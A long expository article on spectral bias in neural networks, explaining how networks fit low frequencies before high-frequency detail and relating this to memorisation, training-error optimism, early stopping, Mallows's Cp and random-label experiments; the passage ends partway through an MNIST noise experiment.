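# Spectral bias and the memorisation of high-frequency detail in neural networks trained on small datasets

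## Frequencies, residuals and out-of-sample error

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying part of a pattern before the rapidly varying part. A neural network can be treated here as a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters, that turns an input, such as a photograph or today's weather map, into an output, such as a label or tomorrow's map. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of known examples. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) gave the tendency its usual name in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* and described the functions that networks favour as ones that "vary globally without local fluctuations". The tendency is also commonly called the frequency principle, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it under that name in networks that classify images, in *Frequency Principle*.

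Spectral bias matters most when training examples are scarce. With a large dataset, most of the fine detail that a network eventually fits is real, but with a small one, much of it is specific to the training examples (a measurement error, a quirk of one photograph) and will not recur in new ones. Fitting such detail is memorisation. Training error keeps falling while error on new examples stalls or rises, so training error becomes a poor guide to out-of-sample error.

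### Fitting by gradient descent

The training set has n examples, each pairing an input x with a target y. The model predicts f(x), and the training residual is y − f(x). The training error L is the average of the squared residuals over the n examples. Gradient descent starts from initial parameters θ, usually random, and takes thousands or millions of small steps, each in the direction that lowers L fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − α∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of L and α is the step size. The procedure uses no inputs outside the n examples.

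Out-of-sample error is the average squared error on new examples from the same source. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, split each target into the average target for that input, which they call the true regression function, and a noise term that averages zero. The true regression function has the lowest possible out-of-sample error, which equals the variance of the noise, σ². This noise, called label noise, can be a thermometer's error, a wrong tag on a photograph, or some influence on the outcome that the input does not record.

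Training error is usually lower than out-of-sample error because training chooses the parameters to make the training residuals small. The course notes for *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also give a smaller reason, which is that new inputs differ from the training inputs. To remove this second effect, statisticians often consider new targets at the training inputs. The expected gap between out-of-sample error and training error is called the optimism of the training error.

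The gap between training and out-of-sample error, called optimism, can account for all of the out-of-sample error. Lecture slides for LMU Munich's *Introduction to Machine Learning* describe a deliberately silly procedure that stores the training data and returns the stored target for any stored input. Its training error is zero, however badly it predicts other inputs. The slides also show polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 9 fitted to one small dataset, with training errors of 0.036, 0.003 and 0.001. They label the cubic "pretty OK" and the ninth-degree curve as overfitting, even though it has the lowest training error.

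A fit interpolates the data when every training residual is zero, and ordinary networks can easily interpolate their training data. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) notes that the leading networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, each had at least 1.5 million parameters, and that such networks can fit pure noise.

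### Functions as sums of waves

The wave sin(2πkx) completes k cycles as x runs from 0 to 1, and k is its frequency. Nearly any function on that interval is a sum of such sine and cosine waves, each with its own coefficient. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that smooth functions have small coefficients at high frequencies because fast waves can only add wiggles. Functions with jumps or sharp corners need the fast waves. In the simplest illustration of spectral bias in Xu and colleagues, a network learns the target sin(x) + sin(2x). Early in training its output is close to sin(x) alone, and the second wave appears later.

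A residual is also a function of the input, so the same arithmetic applies to it. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a physics paper, sets this out for a network with a single input. It reports that the low-frequency components of the residual decay much faster than the high-frequency ones, and that in many situations a non-negligible high-frequency residual remains after the training error has effectively stopped falling.

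### Two meanings of "high-frequency"

"Frequency" has only one possible meaning when there is one input and one output, but it has two for images, and the literature uses "high-frequency" for both.

Function frequency is how fast a model's output varies as its input changes. Xu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones. The input is a list of 784 pixel intensities, and the frequency along one pixel's axis measures how quickly the output changes with that pixel's intensity. If the classifier has strong high-frequency components, a small change to a few pixels may flip its answer. Spatial frequency is how fast intensity changes between neighbouring pixels in an image, and doesn't depend on the model. A blank image has only frequency zero, and a sharp edge contributes high frequencies.

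The frequency of the function a model computes can be completely different from the spatial frequencies it uses in an image. For example, a model could output the strength of the finest possible checkerboard pattern in an image. This function is very smooth because its output rises in proportion to the pattern's strength, yet it depends only on the highest spatial frequency. A model that outputs sin(1000 × average brightness) ignores all spatial detail, but its output oscillates rapidly as the image gets brighter.

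In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) studied function frequency and spatial frequency in one experiment. They perturbed the training labels of photographs by a sine wave that varied along a direction in image space, and chose a striped pattern as that direction. The function frequency was how fast the sine oscillated, and the spatial frequency was how fine the stripes were. When they fixed the function frequency and varied the spatial frequency, the network learned the perturbation most readily with coarse stripes. They leave the cause open. Coarse patterns are stronger in natural images, where amplitude falls roughly as one over spatial frequency, which could explain the result, but the network's convolutional design could also be responsible.

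Whether networks learn low frequencies first depends on which kind of frequency is meant. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes "wide misconceptions" on this point and argues that the claim is true of function frequency but need not be true of spatial frequency. It accepts that networks will still often favour coarse image content, because coarse content dominates most real datasets. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts earlier studies into the same two groups but reports the low-to-high order in both. The 2024 paper's more careful reading seems better, because the order in the spatial case depends on what the images contain.

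When a network takes a pixel's coordinates as input and returns the brightness there, the image is the function being learned, so fine detail in the image is fast variation in the function. For a classifier, or for a model that turns one weather map into the next, spatial frequency and function frequency are different quantities, and function frequency is much harder to measure. Spatial frequency can be measured with one Fourier transform of an image or an error map. Measuring function frequency would require a transform over every input at once, and the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so experimenters use proxies. Because the two quantities differ, a finding about spatial frequency may not hold for function frequency.

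### Modes and eigenvalues

Gradient descent reduces some parts of the error faster than others. For a model whose output depends linearly on its parameters, the error splits into components that shrink independently, each a fixed pattern across the training examples. The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* describes each component as following "its own, solitary path to the minimum". Each pattern, called a mode or eigenvector, has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast its error shrinks, and one step of size α multiplies that error by 1 − αλ. With a step size of 0.5, the error in a mode with eigenvalue 1 halves at every step and falls to about a thousandth after ten. A mode with eigenvalue 0.01 still has 95% of its error after ten steps and needs more than 900 to get below 1%. Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but very wide ones behave nearly as if they were, and their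 modes with large eigenvalues tend to vary slowly across inputs.

### Eight points

A small example shows why a few data points do not determine fine detail. Suppose the inputs are the eight points x = 0, 1/8, …, 7/8 and the targets are sin(2πx), without noise. The targets are then 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1 and −0.71.

The much faster wave sin(2π·9x) has exactly the same eight values. At x = j/8 its angle is 2π·9j/8, which is 2πj/8 plus j complete turns, and complete turns don't change a sine. Halfway between neighbouring points, the two waves have equal size and opposite sign. At x = 3/16, for example, the slow wave is at 0.92 and the fast one at −0.92. Frequencies 1, 9, 17 and 25 all fit the eight targets equally well, an effect called aliasing. Muthukumar and colleagues state the general rule that frequencies k and k + n coincide at n evenly spaced points, and compare it to a spinning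 fan that seems to stand still under a strobe light.

Someone who fits frequency 9 when the truth is frequency 1 has a training error of zero and an out-of-sample error of 1. Predicting zero everywhere would have done better, with an error of 0.5. Any blend of the two waves whose weights add up to one also passes through all eight points, so there are infinitely many perfect fits, some excellent and some useless, and the training error is the same for all of them. (Uneven spacing would spoil the exact match between these two waves, but it would not cure the shortage. Eight equations cannot pin down more than eight unknown coefficients.)

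The data therefore cannot determine whether the frequency is 1 or 9, and a neural network's spectral bias favours 1. This is a good guess for most natural data, but Xu and colleagues show that it fails on the parity function, which multiplies ten inputs that are each +1 or −1, so that changing any one sign flips the output. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible input combinations. In this sample, the function appeared to have low-frequency components that the full function lacks, and the trained network's output was wrong at almost every frequency.

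Belis and colleagues consider the problem of estimating a probability distribution over bit strings from a sample. They write the distribution as a sum of wave-like functions defined on those strings. The sampling error in each coefficient has about the same absolute size at every frequency. If the true distribution is smooth, its high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, so the sampling error is much larger than the coefficients themselves. Belis and colleagues therefore treat large high-frequency coefficients in the sample as artefacts of having few data, and filter them out. This argument depends on the true distribution being smooth, an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the sample.

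Noise adds a separate problem. Suppose each of the eight targets is sin(2πx) plus an independent error with standard deviation 0.3, so that σ² is 0.09. A curve that passes through all eight targets also fits their errors. If someone then takes new measurements at the same eight inputs, the curve's expected squared error is 2σ², or 0.18, because the old and new errors both contribute. The expected squared error of the true sine wave would be 0.09.

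The signal here is entirely at frequency 1, while the noise is spread across all frequencies. Muthukumar and colleagues show that when n waves fit n values of pure noise, the noise spreads evenly over them in expectation, with σ²/n going to each. Eight waves are enough to interpolate the eight points, and three of them are the constant and the sine and cosine of frequency 1. Fitting those three first captures all of the signal and, in expectation, three eighths of the noise, while the other five capture only noise.

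| Fit | Expected training error | Expected error on fresh targets at the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Constant and frequency 1 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| All eight waves | 0 | 0.18 |
| The true sine wave | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Training error falls from 0.59 to 0.056 in the first stage and to zero in the second. Most of the first fall is learning, though the network also fits a little noise along with the signal, and all of the second is memorisation. We can separate the two in the table only because the example specifies the true signal. In real data nobody knows at which frequency the signal ends, and some fine detail, such as hair in a portrait or the edge of a rain band, belongs to the signal.

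Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, find a similar order in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Modes with large eigenvalues carry the global features of the data and are learned first. Modes with the smallest eigenvalues belong to individual training samples and are learned last. Where the two groups are well separated, stopping training at the right time could keep the global features without memorising the samples. Where they overlap, the training error falls continuously as the model fits both, and the question is how much of a given fall is learning, how much is memorisation, and whether the training residuals alone are enough to tell.

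## Before deep learning: early stopping and the optimism of training error

Long before deep networks existed, statisticians and applied mathematicians had worked out how training error and out-of-sample error differ in models that are linear in their parameters. Part of the mathematics comes from inverse problems, which involve recovering a cause from its measured effect, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. Blurring averages neighbouring points, so it nearly erases fine detail and leaves coarse structure almost intact. Undoing the blur means multiplying the faint fine-scale part of the measurement by a very large number, which amplifies any measurement error at that scale by the same factor.

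### Landweber iteration

Louis Landweber (1951), in *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, a dissertation on the flow around elongated bodies, proposed solving such problems by repeated small corrections. Let A be the known operation that turns a cause x into an effect y (the blur, for example). Starting from x = 0, each step replaces x with

x + ωAᵀ(y − Ax).

The term in brackets is the residual, Aᵀ (the transpose of A) converts it into a correction to x, and ω is a small step size. This is gradient descent on the squared residual. *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (2020) treats "Landweber" as another name for gradient descent with a constant step.

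Christian Clason's lecture notes, *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), give short proofs for the case where the measurement includes an error of size at most δ. The residual shrinks at every step, but the distance between x and the true cause is certain to shrink only while the residual is larger than 2δ. Later the distance starts to grow, and for many noisy measurements it grows without limit. This behaviour is called semi-convergence. Landweber had proved convergence for measurements that some cause could have produced exactly, and wrote of the other cases only that the sequence "may give useful successive approximations".

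Even the true cause leaves a residual of up to δ, so a guess with a much smaller residual has started to reproduce the measurement error. The discrepancy principle, which *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) credits to Morozov, therefore stops the iteration at the first step where the residual is no larger than τδ, for some τ a little above 1. Clason's notes advise keeping τ below 2, since otherwise the iteration would stop while further steps were still certain to help. The rule needs no extra computation, because each step computes the residual anyway, but it requires a value for δ.

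Strand's *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974) examined how the iteration responds to each singular function, or mode, of the operator and gave a way to shape that response. The same decomposition gives exact results for regression.

### The gradient-descent filter

Take a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of features of the input, with the weights θ as its parameters. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the n training inputs, so that the fitted values are f = Φθ. Gradient descent from θ = 0 repeatedly adds ηΦᵀ(y − f) to θ, where the step size η absorbs the constant factor in the gradient. Multiplying this update by Φ removes the parameters from view:

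f ← f + ηK(y − f), with K = ΦΦᵀ.

K is the Gram matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the dot product of their features, and it determines how far a residual on example j moves the prediction on example i. Each step multiplies the residual y − f by I − ηK, where I is the identity matrix. After t steps the residual is (I − ηK)ᵗy, and the fit is

f = (I − (I − ηK)ᵗ)y.

The eigenvectors of K are the modes. Along mode i, with eigenvalue λᵢ, gradient descent has by then fitted the fraction

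sᵢ = 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ

of whatever the targets contain. As long as ηλᵢ lies between 0 and 1, this fraction climbs steadily from 0 towards 1. Clason's notes derive the same expression for Landweber's iteration.

Suppose the targets are y = g + ε, where g is the true regression function at the training inputs and ε is the label noise, independent across examples, with variance σ². Let gᵢ and εᵢ be the components of g and ε along mode i. The modes are perpendicular and have unit length, so every εᵢ also has variance σ².

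The training residual along mode i is (1 − sᵢ)(gᵢ + εᵢ), and its expected square is

(1 − sᵢ)²gᵢ² + (1 − sᵢ)²σ².

For fresh targets at the same inputs, with new noise ε′, the error along mode i is (1 − sᵢ)gᵢ − sᵢεᵢ + ε′ᵢ. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves an expected square of

(1 − sᵢ)²gᵢ² + sᵢ²σ² + σ².

The signal term (1 − sᵢ)²gᵢ² is the same in both expressions and cancels on subtraction. What remains is σ²(1 + sᵢ² − (1 − sᵢ)²), or 2sᵢσ². Averaging over the n examples gives the optimism:

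optimism = (2σ²/n) Σsᵢ.

The sum Σsᵢ is the effective degrees of freedom. It starts at 0 and reaches n when the model interpolates. The formula holds at every step of training. Once the model has fully learned the signal, the training error is (σ²/n)Σ(1 − sᵢ)² and the error on fresh targets is σ² + (σ²/n)Σsᵢ².

The expression for fresh targets is smallest when the fitted fraction of each mode is sᵢ = gᵢ²/(gᵢ² + σ²). This fraction is zero for a mode with no signal, one half when the squared signal equals the noise variance, and close to one when the signal is very strong. Gradient descent cannot set these fractions separately, because one number t determines them all. Early stopping therefore works well when the signal is in the modes with large eigenvalues (usually the slowly varying ones in a wide neural network) and badly when it is in the others.

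### A hundred points

Suppose there are n = 100 training examples with noise variance σ² = 1, and the step size is 0.5. Five modes have eigenvalue 1 and hold all the signal. The other 95 have eigenvalue 0.01 and hold only noise.

| Step | Fraction of each noise-only mode fitted | Effective degrees of freedom | Training error | Error on fresh targets, same inputs | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
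| 10 | 0.05 | 9.6 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| 139 | 0.50 | 52.7 | 0.24 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 99.4 | 0.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

By step 10 only a thousandth of the signal's amplitude remains unfitted, so further training fits almost nothing but noise. Between steps 10 and 139 the training error falls by almost three quarters, while the error on fresh targets rises by nearly a quarter. By step 1000 the training error is zero to two decimal places and the error on fresh targets is almost 2σ², as it was for the curve through all eight points.

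The best stopping time depends on the strength of the signal. If the signal's average square over the 100 examples is 1, the error on fresh targets is lowest at step 4, at about 1.048. The discrepancy principle with τ = 1.05 would stop a little early, at step 2, where the error is 1.09, but this is much better than training for many more steps.

The training errors alone could not have revealed this, as a second dataset shows. Its noise variance is halved to 0.5, each of the 95 slow modes has a signal with expected square 0.5, and the five fast modes are adjusted so that their total signal plus noise is unchanged. Each mode contains as much signal plus noise as before, so the expected training error is identical at every step, including the 0.86, 0.24 and 0.00 in the table. But the error on fresh targets is now 0.96 at step 10, 0.76 at step 139 and 0.99 at step 1000. Training from step 10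 to step 139 was pure memorisation in the original dataset, but in this one it reduces the error on fresh targets.

The two cases differ in σ². Given σ² = 0.5, the discrepancy principle with τ = 1.05 would stop at step 55 with an error of 0.83, so it does respond to the difference. It can do so only because it is given the noise variance, which cannot be inferred from the training errors.

### Mallows and Efron

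Statisticians came to the same correction through a different problem, which was how to choose explanatory variables. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression never increases the residual sum of squares (RSS), so that sum cannot show when to stop adding. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, described a statistic that can help. It grew out of conversations with Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963, and the C is in Daniel's honour. For a model with p coefficients and n observations,

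Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p,

where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance.

The 2p in Cp follows from the filter formula. Least squares fits p directions completely and the rest not at all, so its effective degrees of freedom are p and its optimism is 2pσ²/n. Adding this to the training error RSS/n gives an unbiased estimate of the error on fresh targets. Subtracting σ² from that estimate and multiplying by n/σ² gives Cp.

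In 1973 Mallows extended the statistic to any estimate that is linear in the targets, replacing p with the trace of the matrix that maps targets to fitted values. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives one such estimate. With a penalty of strength f, a mode with eigenvalue λ contributes λ/(f + λ) to the trace, so it counts as a fraction of a degree of freedom. Early-stopped gradient descent is also linear in the targets, so the extended statistic applies to it too, with Σsᵢ as the trace.

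The noise estimate is the weak point when data are few. Mallows's σ̂² can be the residual sum of squares of the full model, which includes every candidate variable, divided by the number of observations left over after fitting its coefficients. If the full model interpolates the data, its residuals are zero and no observations are left over, so the estimate is zero divided by zero.

Mallows also warned against choosing whichever subset has the smallest Cp. With uncorrelated variables and a large sample, where the rule can be analysed exactly, it keeps a variable whenever its t-statistic exceeds √2 in size, and its worst-case expected error is 165% of that of least squares with all the variables. On a real dataset with ten variables, 39 of the 58 subsets examined passed a test of adequacy, so the data gave little reason to prefer any one of them. Choosing the strength of a ridge penalty by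 the same criterion did much better. With uncorrelated variables, it beat full least squares whenever there were at least four of them. This is probably because a search through many subsets is likely to find one that scores low by chance, while a ridge penalty has only one parameter to tune. Early stopping also has only one parameter, the stopping time, so it may share this advantage, though Mallows did not analyse that case.

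The word "optimism" comes from Efron's *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986). One of his examples is a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. A logistic regression with two parameters predicted success or failure from the distance of the kick and got 31 of the 100 wrong. Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012, which is its optimism. He then refitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, drawn at random. It got 8 of them wrong, a rate of 0.400, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066, more than five times its value on the full data.

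Efron showed that expected optimism depends on how much each target affects its own prediction. For squared error, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write the result as

optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yⱼ, f(xⱼ)),

where Cov is the covariance, over repeated draws of the noise, between the target for example j and the model's prediction for it. A procedure that ignores the targets has no optimism. A lookup table returns each target exactly, so each covariance is σ² and the optimism is 2σ². For gradient descent on a linear model the covariances add up to σ²Σsᵢ, which gives the earlier formula again. The covariance version does not require a linear model. As *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts, Efron later used it to define degrees of freedom for any fitting procedure.

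Adding the estimated optimism corrects training error on average over many possible datasets, but someone with a small dataset has only one. Efron ran 100 simulated trials with 20 data points each. The true error rate averaged 0.342 and the training error rate 0.254, and adding the estimated optimism removed the bias. But across the trials, the estimate had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual gap between the two rates, so the correction tended to be smallest when training error most understated the true error. *Cross-validation* (2021) proves a similar result for least squares. In large samples, Cp is uncorrelated with the error of the particular fitted model, and is better understood as an estimate of the average error of models fitted in that way.

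### Choosing when to stop

Researchers who trained neural networks around 1990 mostly avoided estimating the noise variance by holding some data back. They trained on one part of the data, measured the error on the other part, and stopped when that error began to increase. In 1995, Dodier traced this method to Morgan and Bourlard and to Weigend and colleagues. It needs no theory of the model, but it leaves fewer examples for training, which hurts most when the dataset is small.

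Stopping at the first increase in held-out error may also be premature. *Temporal Evolution of Generalization During Learning in Linear Networks* (Baldi and Chauvin, 1991) studies linear networks with n inputs and n outputs. Under simple assumptions, and with small enough initial weights, the held-out error has a single minimum over training time. Otherwise it can have up to n local minima of different depths, as well as long plateaus. The network learns different modes at different speeds, so the error can rise as one mode fits noise and fall again as a slower one fits signal.

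Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, analysed gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. After training time t, it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−tλ) of a mode with eigenvalue λ. Ridge regression with a penalty of strength 1/t fits the fraction λ/(λ + 1/t). When tλ is 0.1, gradient descent fits 9.5% of the mode and ridge fits 9.1%. When tλ is 1 they fit 63% and 50%, and when it is 10 they fit almost 100% and 91%. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge fit, for any t and any set of inputs.

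They also showed that the weights after each step of gradient descent from zero exactly solve a least-squares problem with a penalty specific to that step. The penalty is heaviest on the modes with small eigenvalues and weakens as training continues. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extended this equivalence to any schedule of step sizes.

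Theorists have also looked for stopping rules that need no held-out data. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derived one by balancing the signal not yet fitted against the noise already fitted. An earlier analysis by Bühlmann and Yu had relied on an "oracle" rule, which uses facts about the true function that practitioners don't have. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013), replaced the oracle with a rule computed from the data and proved that, for certain classes of smooth functions, no method can achieve a better worst-case rate of error.

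*Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) extends Morozov's rule to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step and is closer to how people train networks. Classification is less settled. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that early stopping can need far fewer examples than interpolation, but it again relies on an oracle stopping time. One obstacle is that people usually train classifiers on the logistic loss but judge them by the share of wrong labels, so the training error does not measure the quantity of interest.

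### New inputs

The formula for optimism assumes that the noise is independent between examples and has the same known variance for each. It also assumes that the model is linear, so K stays fixed during training, and that the stopping time does not depend on the targets, since otherwise the fit would no longer be linear in them. Finally, it assumes that the fresh targets belong to the original inputs. This last assumption fails in nearly every use of a trained model, because the model has to predict for inputs it has never seen.

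Prediction error is usually higher at new inputs than at the old ones, which Efron attributes to new inputs tending to lie further from the training data. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares the expected error at new inputs is never below the expected error at the old ones, whatever the true function. If the inputs are normally distributed and the model can represent the true function, fitting p coefficients adds σ²p/n to the expected error at the old inputs and σ²p/(n − p − 1) at new ones. With 100 examples, these increases are 0.050σ² and 0.053σ² for 5 coefficients, and 0.9σ² and 10σ² for 90. Cp accounts only for the increase at the old inputs. In 20 simulated trials by Efron, its mean squared error was 0.35 as an estimate of the error at the old inputs and 1.71 as an estimate of the error at new ones.

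Ali and colleagues' formula for new inputs shows where the extra error comes from. In a direction where the training inputs have variance v, the fitted noise contributes σ²/n times (1 − e^(−tv))²/v times the variance of new inputs in that direction. If the two variances are equal, this matches the formula for old inputs. In a small sample, though, some directions have a training variance far below their true variance by chance. For these directions, the factor (1 − e^(−tv))²/v is small early in training, about t²v, but after long training it approaches 1/v, which can be very large. Stopping early therefore limits the error they add.

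Prediction error is usually higher at new inputs than at the training inputs, but it can be lower. Rosset and Tibshirani found that under a heavy ridge penalty the variance of the predictions is smaller at new inputs, and the total error can be smaller too. Every model that interpolates has n effective degrees of freedom and an expected error of 2σ² on fresh targets at the training inputs, so classical theory rates them all equally. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) points out that some of these models approach the lowest possible error at new inputs as the dataset grows. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) proposes a replacement for degrees of freedom that can distinguish between interpolating models, based on the squared weights that a prediction at a new input places on the training targets.

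When there is any noise, training to interpolation is never optimal at the old inputs, because reducing sᵢ slightly from 1 always lowers the error. It can, however, be optimal at new inputs. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) analyses a family of kernel models (models that predict from similarities between inputs) trained on data in which a fraction of the labels are random. For one kernel in the family, training to interpolation is optimal when at most about 26% of the labels are random, and stopping early is strictly better above that threshold. The threshold does not depend on the amount of data.

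## 2016 to 2022: experiments on what networks learn first

Deep networks are not linear in their parameters, so the exact formulas for early stopping do not strictly apply to them. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers studied them by experiment instead. Many added artificial noise to the training data to measure how much of the signal and how much of the noise a network had fitted at each step.

### Random labels

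In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 after replacing each label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can fit such labels only by memorising them. They used the same optimiser and settings as for the true labels.

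The table gives results for three networks trained without regularisation (deliberate measures against overfitting). Guessing would get 10% of the test photographs right.

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | True | 100% | 76.07% |
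| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Every network reached a training accuracy of at least 99.8%, while test accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%. Nobody could tell from training accuracy which networks had learned to recognise anything, or which of the three trained on true labels would do best on new photographs.

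The networks also memorised random labels easily, taking only a small constant factor longer than they took to fit the true ones. They could fit images made of random pixels too, and started fitting these sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give each its own label. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels with no adjustment to its settings.

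They also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can reproduce any targets for n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough, and the networks in the table have at least 13 times as many. In the experiments, gradient descent found the right weights, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

Regularisation made only a modest difference. Random cropping of the photographs and weight decay (a penalty on large weights, like the ridge penalty) together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Early stopping had mixed results. On ImageNet, with true labels and no regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and had fallen to 59.80% by the end of training. On CIFAR-10, stopping early brought no gain. (Even the ImageNet gain is slightly flattering, because Zhang and colleagues located the peak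 using the test photographs themselves.)

In further experiments, each CIFAR-10 label was random with some probability and otherwise true. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and their final test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They evidently learned something from the true labels, but the final errors do not show whether they did so before memorising the random ones.

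### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, directly examined what networks learn first. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

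This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that early stopping brought no gain on CIFAR-10. They probably saw no gain because they used the original labels, few of which are wrong. In the linear theory, optimism is proportional to the variance of the label noise, so stopping early helps little when there is little noise to memorise.

Arpit and colleagues also tracked how complicated each network's function was. They searched around each held-out image for a tiny change, at most 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, that would flip the predicted class. The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which they found one. It rose during training on both real and random data, but it was higher for random data, and it rose sharply when networks moved from learning real patterns to fitting random labels. The ratio is a rough proxy for the function's frequency, though it only reflects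 variation near class boundaries.

In another test, Arpit and colleagues examined whether networks learn real examples one by one, as they would by pure memorisation. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from 100 different random starts, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. If every example were equally hard, the counts would follow a binomial distribution. They did for random images, but for real data the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. This suggests that the easy examples shared a pattern with many others.

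The time needed to reach 100% training accuracy also grew much faster with the number of examples for noise than for real data, because a random example has to be fitted on its own, while a new real example is partly predictable from the others. So the speed of fitting gave information about memorisation that the final training accuracy did not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels without lowering held-out accuracy on real ones, and did this better than the other regularisers tested.

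Labels drawn uniformly at random are an extreme kind of noise because they have no relation to the images. Real labelling errors often depend on what an image shows. If annotators regularly mistake huskies for wolves, for example, a network could learn that pattern early.

### Ten sine waves

Arpit also co-authored the 2018 paper by Rahaman and colleagues that named spectral bias. They describe the paper as a first step towards formalising the earlier results. They replaced the loose idea of a simple pattern with frequency, which they could control exactly in an artificial problem.

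The target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, each with a random phase. The training set was 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, enough to distinguish frequencies up to about 100. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Rahaman and colleagues trained it for 80,000 steps, using all 200 points at every step. Every 100 steps they computed the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its amplitude at each of the ten frequencies by the target's. They averaged the results over ten runs.

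When all ten waves had amplitude 1, the network fitted the lower frequencies first. It did the same in a second version, where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. A wave's contribution to the squared error is half its squared amplitude, so the wave at frequency 50 made up about 26% of the target's variance and the one at frequency 5 about 0.3%. Fitting the frequency-50 wave first would have lowered the training error by far more, so the network's order depended on frequency and not on how much error each wave accounted for.

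The data in this experiment had no noise, and the spectrum was computed from the 200 training points. The experiment therefore measured the training residual but did not show what the network did between those points, where a wave of much higher frequency could have matched the same targets.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how easily changes to a network's parameters disrupt the waves it has fitted. They trained a network on nine waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies from 10 to 50, then moved its parameters a fixed distance in a random direction and recomputed the spectrum, averaging over 100 directions. The high-frequency components were much less robust than the low-frequency ones. They conclude that high frequencies require many parameters to be finely tuned together, so only a small part of the parameter space can express them. This offers an intuition for why networks learn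 them late during gradient descent, although most later theory relies on kernels.

The order in which a network learns frequencies also depends on where the inputs lie. In another experiment, the inputs were 1,000 points on a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with a chosen number of petals. The target was a sum of waves along the curve with frequencies from 20 to 200. More petals made the high frequencies easier to learn. When a curve repeatedly folds in and out, the network could produce a fast wave along it from a function that varies slowly across the plane. Real images probably lie on a complicated surface in the space of possible pixel values, so a pattern that varies rapidly along this surface may be easier to learn than its frequency there suggests.

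### Fast and slow noise

To test the idea on real data, Rahaman and colleagues took MNIST images from two classes, with targets 0 and 1, and added the noise β sin(k‖x‖) to each target. Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of 784 pixel values, which is larger for images with more ink. The constant k sets the function frequency of the noise, and β sets its size. They trained the network on these noisy targets and measured its error on separate images with clean targets.

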